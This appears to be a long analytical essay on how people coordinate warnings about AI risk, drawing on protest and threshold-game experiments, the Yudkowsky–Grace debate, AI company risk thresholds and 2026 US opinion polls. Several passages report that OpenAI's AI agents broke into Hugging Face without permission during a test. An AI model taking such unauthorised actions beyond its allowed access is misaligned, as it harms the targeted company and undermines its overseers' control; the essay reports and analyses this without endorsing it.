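A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. About 17% were planning to go or thought it more likely than not. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Those who had guessed lower learned that the march would be more popular than they had thought, and those who had guessed higher learned that it would be less popular. Two weeks later, 1,234 students reported whether they had marched.

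Students who had underestimated turnout raised their estimates and became less likely to march, while those who had overestimated it lowered their estimates and became more likely to march. Threshold models such as Granovetter's predict the opposite, that students become more likely to march when they learn to expect more people to join them.

The students probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, because a hint that marching was popular should then have pushed them towards marching. They also seem to have been fairly frank. Using the same list method as in Saudi Arabia, the researchers found no sign that students were hiding support for Hong Kong's independence. They did find signs of hidden support for political violence. When asked directly, 22% of students said they supported it, compared with about 39% according to the list method.

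The weak point is the small number of marchers. Only 3% of the students, about 37 people, said they had gone, so the estimated effect depends on the choices of a few dozen students at one march. The drop from 17% to 3% is also a reason for caution about studies that measure only intentions, though it may have been larger because a bookseller who had been expected to lead the march withdrew that morning out of fear for his safety.

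Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why expecting a larger turnout might make people less likely to march. If a march needs a certain number of people to succeed, someone who expects a big crowd may feel she can stay at home. The students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And joining a small march shows more commitment than joining a large one. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with more extreme views, which fits the third reason.

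To illustrate the first reason, suppose a company will hold a safety review if at least ten of a laboratory's 21 researchers sign a letter. One researcher's signature determines whether the review happens only if exactly nine of the other 20 sign. If each of them signs independently with the same probability, the chances of this are as follows.

| Chance that each colleague signs | Average number of colleagues who sign | Chance that her signature decides the matter |
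|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 6 | 7% |
| 45% | 9 | 18% |
| 60% | 12 | 7% |
| 80% | 16 | 0.05% |

News that raises her estimate from 20% to 45% makes her signature far more likely to matter, but a rise from 45% to 80% leaves her with almost no practical reason to sign. Signing becomes less embarrassing with each row down the table. Up to about nine expected signatures, both considerations push her towards signing. Beyond that, the practical reason weakens while the embarrassment keeps falling, so what she does depends on whether she cares more about getting the review or about how she looks.

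The participants in Pittsburgh and Riyadh had no such reason to hold back. A man who registered his wife for a job service gained the chance that she would earn wages, however many of his neighbours did the same, and a donor in Pittsburgh got his bonus whatever other people gave. Acting was safer when others acted too, and it was no less useful. The students in Hong Kong, by contrast, were contributing to a result that everyone would share.

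Cantoni and colleagues think the setting also mattered. Hong Kong's government still protected basic rights of assembly at the time, and the march was part of a long movement, so a student who missed it could go to a later one. They expect other people's participation to encourage people more in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or crush the opposition.

A debate about a technology is usually long and legal, like the Hong Kong marches. But a scientist who speaks up mostly risks her standing among colleagues, and that risk falls when others speak up too. Early speakers probably encourage others to join, while later ones partly take the place of people who would otherwise have spoken. A growing list of signatures therefore may not always attract more.

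Taking part once may also make a person more likely to do so again. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, though their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. An organiser who wants researchers to keep speaking about a danger might therefore do better to ask each one for something only they can supply, such as an account of their own work, than to tell them how many people have already signed.

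## Is one agreed threshold better than many partial signals?

The researchers deciding whether to sign that letter knew that ten signatures would get them a safety review. People who worry about a new technology rarely know how many voices would change anything, or how much evidence would justify speaking. If a field agreed in advance on a sign that meant "act now", each person could wait for it and then speak without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thinks there will never be such a sign for AI. Grace thinks people could create one but doubts that they need it.

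### Yudkowsky's case against an agreed sign

Yudkowsky starts by claiming that breakthroughs look distant until shortly before they happen, even to the people who make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. People who can't see how to build something tend to say it is decades away, whether it is actually fifty years away or two.

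These two anecdotes suit Yudkowsky's argument, but he doesn't count the experts who expected a breakthrough that came late or never. Fermi's figure also suggests that experts may be able to give a useful warning of a breakthrough even when they can't predict its date. If he was 90% sure that a chain reaction was impossible, the remaining 10% chance would have justified a good deal of preparation for an atomic bomb.

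Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier than it had looked. Yudkowsky thinks this will keep happening. If experts rate a hundred tasks as equally hard for a machine, they will overestimate the difficulty of some and underestimate others. Machines will mostly master the overestimated tasks first, so "that turned out to be easy" will often be a fair comment. He thought AlphaGo's success did reflect fairly general methods, but he accepted that anyone could argue otherwise.

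Yudkowsky concluded that people would dispute every sign short of AGI itself. Leading researchers had already said they would believe AGI was close only if they could see how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or found an AI impressively smart in conversation. He thought none of this would happen until someone had nearly built AGI.

He also doubts that an alarm would do much for people who are doing nothing now. An institution that ignores a danger because it is making several mistakes at once will probably make more after the next warning. While raising money for MIRI, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He suggests that anyone who thinks they are waiting for evidence imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date and agreed on what to do about it. If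 acting would then feel much easier, something other than doubt about the date was holding them back.

Events since 2017 support the claim about reinterpretation best. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics shortly before AGI still saying that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now converse well, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Yet people still disagree about how close AGI is. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, calls the language models behind these systems "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). People can dispute even test scores, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%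 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software used with it.

The claim about distance is harder to judge, because nobody knows how far away a breakthrough was until it has happened. But people at the leading edge no longer sound much like Wright and Fermi. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, rather than telling the public that the goal is fifty years away. It may miss that target.

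Yudkowsky's worst prediction was that the heads of major AI groups would go on writing articles against worrying about extinction. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Neither man waited for a sign that everyone accepted. Yudkowsky could reply that he had allowed for blatant signs very near the end, and that this may be such a case. Even so, people can start to speak while they still disagree about what the signs mean, as Grace had argued.

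### Building an alarm

Grace points out that fire alarms are man-made. Somebody decided how much smoke should set one off, connected the detector to a bell, and taught people to go outside when it rings. She thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to look for an alarm among developments in the technology, because an alarm's power comes mostly from arrangements that people make beforehand.

An event can be unmistakable and still fail as an alarm if nobody has made those arrangements. Grace considers the bombing of Hiroshima, which gave the world a natural moment to take nuclear weapons seriously. It isn't clear what the equivalent of leaving the building would have been. If it was surrender, Japan still hadn't surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace adds that she doesn't know the history well and that surrendering may not be much like evacuating.

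With an evacuation rule, everyone in a dormitory knows what to do when the fire alarm rings, and nobody has to admit to being afraid. The dean writes the rule long before any fire, so it doesn't make her look frightened. The campus police who clear the building are following the rule, and the students leave to avoid trouble with the police. In one film that Grace describes, people sat through a fire alarm waiting for instructions but moved quickly when someone in a vest told them to go.

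A person can also make a rule for herself. Grace describes someone who plays down the smoke but promises to leave the building if the alarm rings. This person seems calm when she makes the promise, and it gives her a reason to leave later regardless of how she feels then.

An authority can also settle how much caution is enough. After an alarming event, one person may want a serious discussion while another wants to flee the country, and each may think the other ridiculous. A rule that specifies the action avoids this disagreement. Grace's proposed AI alarm combines a measure of risk, a public alert when the measure reaches a set level, and a specific precaution that specific people have agreed in advance to take. She suggests, not very seriously, that sirens could sound in every building when GPT-7 appears and continue until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe.

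Grace says that the measure "needn't be accurate at all". A dormitory alarm goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires, but everyone still gathers on the lawn. A university would have a similar alarm if it sent all its researchers off to work on AI risk at arbitrary times. The alarm would give no new information about the danger, but Grace wonders whether being cautious at random times might be better than never being cautious enough. It is unclear why anyone should obey an alarm they know to be inaccurate, though in the dormitory the police provide a reason.

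### Paying to avoid a disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups behave when only fear of crossing a dangerous threshold makes them cooperate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pot, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they were free to break their pledges.

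When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one member gave far less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not lower the success rate, as all ten groups reached 150 chips when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Groups did very badly when the threshold was uncertain. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they bought about 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance and lost. In another ten groups, students knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss. Three of those groups had a 9% to 20% chance of avoiding the loss, and they lost too.

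The difference comes from how much a student gains by buying one more chip. If she knows that the threshold is 150 and expects the other nine to give 15 chips each, she can complete the total by buying 15 herself for €6. If she keeps her money, she loses €15. So she pays, and she can trust the others to pay because they face the same choice.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the first 100 don't reduce the risk. Each chip after that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also earns her €0.05, so she gets €0.20 for something that may cost her €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. If all ten students bought every chip they could, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But if the other nine bought all their chips, the tenth could skip the expensive ones and finish with €38 on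 average. Every student faces the same temptation, so the group buys very few chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how narrow the range would have to be for cooperation to return. An expensive chip within the range lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. With the extra €0.05, it is worth its price of €1 only if the width is no more than

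15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

They tested five ranges, each with ten groups of ten students. The second column below applies their formula.

| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
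| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, which leaves the three middle rows as the new evidence. Behaviour changed between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the formula predicted. According to Climate Central, Barrett has said that countries will have a reason to do too little about climate change unless uncertainty about the threshold falls almost to zero. The result for the range of 145 to 155 is slightly more encouraging than his view.

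Students in these experiments had only one chance to pay. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds in which to pay. Each person started with $40, and everyone lost 90% of the money they had kept if the group's payments fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, so repeated play reduced the effect of uncertainty but did not eliminate it.

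Other groups started with the same wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no effect, and the groups that received it had a 38% chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing the range to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half. The chance of avoiding the loss rose to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, that rise could be luck.

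An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by the same two economists in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find better results when groups know how likely each possible threshold is, while others find no clear difference.

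These games involve natural thresholds, such as the point at which a fishery collapses. AI may have a similar threshold, but nobody knows where it is. The experiments suggest that companies will not hold back out of a general fear of going too far, because any one company would give up a lot by doing so and barely change the risk.

People choose the line that a fire alarm marks, so the line can be exact even when the danger is not. This removes the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in the experiments. But nobody loses €15 for passing a chosen line unless someone imposes a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend imposing one, and point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave each country a reason to join if others did. Grace is therefore right that an inaccurate trigger can coordinate people, but the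 authority in her account is responsible for much of that coordination.

### False alarms and graded warnings

Designers of safety systems usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity because missing an emergency is so much worse than a false alarm, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. As a result, most alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

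Even a good detector will mostly give false alarms if the danger is rare. If a danger arises in one month out of a hundred, and an alarm rings in 95% of dangerous months and 10% of safe ones, then over 10,000 months it would ring in 95 dangerous months and 990 safe ones. About eleven alarms in twelve would be false, but people should still heed them if a disaster would do more than about eleven times as much harm as the precaution that prevents it.

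The evidence on how people react to false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes simulator studies in which drivers paid less attention to systems with more false alarms, and others in which the number made little difference. In one study, drivers who had learned from false alarms to ignore the system coped better when it missed a hazard. These findings may not apply to public debates, which last for years, because a driver has only a second or two to react to a beep.

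Volcanoes are a closer comparison, because officials have to decide in public and live with the consequences. In 1976 and 1977, people evacuated the area around La Soufrière, in the Caribbean, but the feared disaster never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that the evacuation was later judged to have been justified, whereas failures to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, and at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019, drew lasting criticism. So a false alarm need not ruin the person who raises it. According to the paper, people become least willing to comply when they hear alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings.

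A graded warning is harder to discredit than a yes-or-no one. If officials give a 9% chance of an eruption this month, a quiet month doesn't prove them wrong, as it would if they had said an eruption was coming. However, a percentage doesn't tell people when to act. One researcher may think 9% is enough to speak about while her colleague waits for 20%, and then neither can count on the other. An authority can solve this by attaching a rule to one level of the scale, such as a ban on campfires when the fire danger reaches a certain rating. This design seems sensible, but the evidence for it comes more from practice with familiar hazards than from experiments that compare the two formats.

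The source of a warning also matters. *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls*, which draws on research about air-quality and weather alerts, reports that people disengage from information they consider partisan, compromised or commercial, and that repeated or irrelevant alerts wear them out. Both findings are a problem for AI, where the best-known danger thresholds come from companies that sell the technology.

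### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

In 2017 Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described an alarm for AGI. AI companies have since described similar alarms for particular dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's dangerous capabilities at levels including High and Critical, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. As Grace recommends, the companies wrote these rules in advance and tied them to precautions.

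OpenAI's scale had a serious test in 2026. In February, the company treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level.

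Two days later OpenAI began to release the model. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers was to have the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The alarm led to restrictions on the model but did not keep it off the market.

The threshold probably did some good. OpenAI tightened its controls when it suspected that Astra had reached the level, more than three weeks before declaring that it had. But OpenAI had another reason for caution that month. In July a swarm of its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so we can't tell how much of its caution came from the threshold.

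OpenAI's rule bound only OpenAI, so the announcement didn't require rivals to slow down or researchers to say anything. The company wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had reached the level, and decided which safeguards were enough. In Grace's dormitory, the dean writes the rule, the police enforce it, and the students obey it. If students could rewrite the rule during a fire drill, they probably wouldn't leave the building.

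In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A good argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone in a close race gives up a lot and may barely slow the field. The student with the €1 chip had the same reason to hold back. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could pause at a time, because only one can be ahead of all the others.

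A yes-or-no threshold can also hide what the people who set it know. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It also said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anyone told only that the model was below the threshold would have missed a good reason to worry.

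It is hard to find any effect of OpenAI's announcement on what people said in public. Within two weeks, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and issued his warning, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, and Amodei had published his essay. But reports on the Hugging Face attack are at least as likely to have prompted people to speak. OpenAI and two outside organisations had released them on 26 August, as Fortune described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

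If the Critical label had given people social cover, we would expect them to cite it. According to ANI's summary, Amodei's essay proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, none of which depends on a model reaching OpenAI's threshold. Testing whether the label helped less prominent people would require counting who spoke before and after 1 September and noting what they cited. The label would also be poor cover for an engineer with doubts if listeners took "our model is dangerously capable" as advertising, which they could.

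### When each kind of warning works better

An agreed threshold is most useful for people who would risk too much by acting alone. A researcher who could lose her career by speaking out has to be nearly certain that others will join her. An ambiguous demonstration will rarely convince her of that, but a rule her colleagues have already accepted might. The same goes for companies that would pause only if their rivals did. The trigger has to be easy to verify, the rule has to specify who must do what, and someone other than the people it binds should decide whether they have complied. Those people are also less likely to tire of the rule if it is rarely triggered.

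The weakness of a threshold is that it shows people the least they can do. The students who knew they needed 150 chips bought 150.9 on average. Groups that received the narrow warning from Hurlstone and colleagues aimed for about $120, which left a 50% chance of disaster, although another $2 each would have made them safe. Once a company has published a threshold, an employee who raises a concern may hear that the model isn't at the Critical level yet. If the threshold is in the wrong place, everyone waits because of the same mistake.

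Partial signals work better than one agreed threshold when experts would dispute any threshold, or when people can do something useful without many others joining them. An engineer can ask a question at a meeting, and a funder can pay for a study, before the field agrees on where danger begins. A mistaken signal also does less damage when people have other evidence to go on. But partial signals may never be enough to get the people with the most to lose to act, and those are sometimes the people who know the most.

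An agreed threshold and partial signals can work together if a public scale of risk attaches fixed duties to certain levels, small at first and more demanding later. The early duties would get people talking before the evidence was overwhelming, and would show whether those bound by the scale keep their promises while that is still easy. A date can also serve as a trigger, because people can't argue about whether it has come, even though it has nothing to do with the danger. Yudkowsky tells people who intend to work on AI safety "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can devise now, and to publish it even if it isn't good enough.

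## Do capability demonstrations and accidents raise public concern?

Grace expects partial signals to raise concern a little at a time, and pollsters have now asked Americans about AI often enough to test that. A capability demonstration, such as a driverless car crossing a city, leaves people to judge whether the technology is dangerous. An accident, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, shows the technology doing harm, though it may not show how much worse the next accident could be.

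Polls measure private concern better than they predict who will speak up. An event could therefore work as a social fire alarm, making people more willing to voice their concern, without changing poll results, much as news of the 2016 election changed public donations in Pittsburgh but not private ones.

### The jump after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for many people it was the first sign that a machine could hold a conversation. The best record of what followed comes from Pew, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The party columns include independents who lean towards each party.

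| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The 14-point rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 is far too large to be chance. About two thirds of it came from people in the middle, as the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Pew changed the question's wording at one point. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 version began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". This change seems too small to explain the rise, and the 2021 and 2022 results are almost identical.

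ChatGPT's release probably doesn't account for the whole 14-point rise in concern. Pew took its 2022 reading in mid-December, about two weeks after the release, and concern had barely moved. By the next reading, in the summer of 2023, OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, the news had been full of AI for months, and well-known researchers had begun to issue warnings. Pew's surveys can't separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of what people said about it.

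In July 2023, Pew found that only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Many of those who became concerned were therefore probably reacting to reports about it rather than to anything they had seen it do.

Since then, far more people have tried the technology, but average concern has stayed the same. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had grown substantially since the summer of 2024, and that roughly one in four adults now used a chatbot every day. Regular users are also more optimistic about AI than adults overall. In a June 2025 poll by YouGov (2025), 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected them to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one, compared with 47% of all adults who expected a negative effect. People who like AI will use it more, so this doesn't prove that using it reduces concern, but it also doesn't support the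 idea that firsthand experience makes people more afraid of it.

The level may have held after 2023 because ChatGPT made people form an opinion on a subject they had never had to think about, which can only happen once. AI companies kept releasing stronger models, and scores on standard tests kept climbing, but for most people each release was a better version of something they had already heard of. On this reading, the series fits a modest version of Grace's ratchet, with one large rise and no sign yet of another. Yudkowsky could point out that the technology has improved a great deal since 2023, while the public's feelings about it have not changed on average.

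Answers to a second long-running question followed a different pattern. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in May 2026. Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer in 2026. So some people may have judged AI less harshly for a while and still felt more concerned than excited about it. The effect of 2023 lasted on the question about concern and excitement but partly wore off on Gallup's. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI are rare, and with only two or three such series it is hard to say which is typical.

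### Opposite trends under a flat average

Average concern in Pew's surveys stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten points among Democrats. Weighting the parties equally gives an average of 52.5% in both years.

Before that, concern had risen by similar amounts in both parties, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats from 2022 to 2023. If an event worries people because of what it shows them, concern should rise about equally in both parties, since a chatbot works the same way for a Republican as for a Democrat. When the parties move apart, people are more likely to be taking their cue from politicians and commentators on their own side.

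The later changes came mostly from the ends of the political spectrum. Pew found that concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed. Donald Trump, who favours rapid AI development, returned to the White House in January 2025, which may have made Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried. His return can't fully explain the Republican decline, because Republican concern had already slipped from 59% to 55% in 2024.

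YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives seem to have grown more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less worried about extinction. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* thought the question's wording probably biased the results. One problem is that people can be concerned about something they think very unlikely because it would be so bad. But a flaw present in both years doesn't explain why liberals' answers changed and conservatives' barely did.

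Fear of AI seems to be becoming associated with one political side, as Grace noticed happens with other fears. This makes it easier for liberals to voice concern among other liberals and harder for conservatives to do so among other conservatives, but neither effect is visible in the average across both groups.

The rise in concern has also differed by age. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of them had been. Gallup found a steeper rise in the same age group, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good going from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

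### After the July 2026 accident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The incident was both a capability demonstration and an accident, because people learned that the agents could do this and that they had done it without permission.

Several of the best surveys were conducted before the break-in was disclosed. Pew interviewed its 3,488 respondents between 22 and 28 June, and Gallup did its fieldwork in May. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of the same questions, one in February and March and the other from 16 June to 19 July, ending just before the disclosure. These surveys are useful as baselines, but the rise in Gallup's figures is not evidence of a response to the break-in.

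The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. Only 11% thought the impact was positive, and the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer.

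The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

A rise of three points is within that margin. Even if opinion hadn't changed, two polls like these would show a rise of at least three points about one time in twelve. The fact that September's figure was the highest since March adds little evidence of a real increase. If Ipsos asked the question every month and opinion never changed, the latest of the seven results would still be the highest about one time in seven.

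The timing is another problem, because OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in when people answered in August. If concern really did rise between August and September, a later event is a more likely cause. There were many such events, including calls for a slower pace from the heads of the companies themselves. About 69% of respondents in September said they had followed that news.

Quinnipiac University provides a better comparison because it asked the same question before and after the break-in. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported 53% and 34%. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September sample was similar in size, the two results are hard to reconcile with a true rise of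 more than about three points in the share expecting more harm. This is the clearest evidence of how the summer's events affected public opinion, and it suggests that they had very little effect. But the question is about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe while still finding AI useful day to day.

Comparing results from different pollsters can mislead badly. A Fox News poll in January 2026, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71%. In late September, a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, put it at 64%, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. These differences more likely come from who each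 pollster interviewed and what answers they offered than from the public growing alarmed in the spring and the July break-in then calming it down. In YouGov's poll only 2% thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in AP-NORC's.

Pollsters also asked about more serious dangers that autumn. The table shows some of the results, which come from Roser, Quinnipiac, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which covers a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico.

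| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | How great a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worried that they would |
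| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in Roser | 9–13 October | Whether AI is a good or bad thing for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

These striking numbers measure how worried people were in the autumn, but without earlier answers to the same question, they don't show whether the break-in had worried them. Opinion can also change a lot without an accident. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%. Over roughly the same period, Pew's average changed by one point. YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel, whereas Pew recruits its own at random. Roser leaves out opt-in panels because he thinks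 they can give very biased results.

The newest survey in Roser's comparison, which he published on 16 November 2026, is the one from mid-October, less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is too soon to tell a lasting change from a brief one.

### Jobs, electricity bills and politics

Even if concern clearly rose during 2026, the break-in would be only one of several possible causes. Worry about jobs is the best documented of the others, and three polls measured it before the disclosure. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% feared that they or someone they lived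 with could lose work because of AI.

Job worries also fit the age pattern. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and this is also the group whose general concern has kept rising. But YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Some people may have come to think that AI will mostly take jobs in industries other than their own.

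Data centres are another, more local cause of concern. They are noisy, and people fear that they will push up the price of electricity. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named the risk of blackouts and 21% named job losses. Only 12% would support a data centre if it added $50 to monthly energy bills. Someone with a large electricity bill might well tell a pollster that AI is bad for society for reasons unrelated to runaway agents.

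The campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about AI. Campaigns tend to widen differences between parties, but the size of the gap on AI depended on the question. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The questions that divided people most were closer to current arguments about what the government should do.

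Warnings from insiders came last, and by mid-September the public had heard about a letter from AI employees, a researcher's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Politico was polling within days of that call. The break-in might have made people take the warnings more seriously, and the companies' leaders might not have issued them without it. In that case the accident would have affected public concern partly through what experts said about it, and no poll of the general public could separate the effect of the accident from that of the warnings.

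One person can have several of these worries. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry was a stream of self-driving trucks running day and night on the road he works. He then brought up *The Terminator*. A pollster would have recorded these concerns as a single answer, that AI is moving too fast.

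In a Quinnipiac poll taken two months after AI agents acting on their own broke into a company, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The break-in doesn't seem to have been foremost in most people's minds, but the poll can't rule out that it had an effect, because nobody knows what the split was in June.

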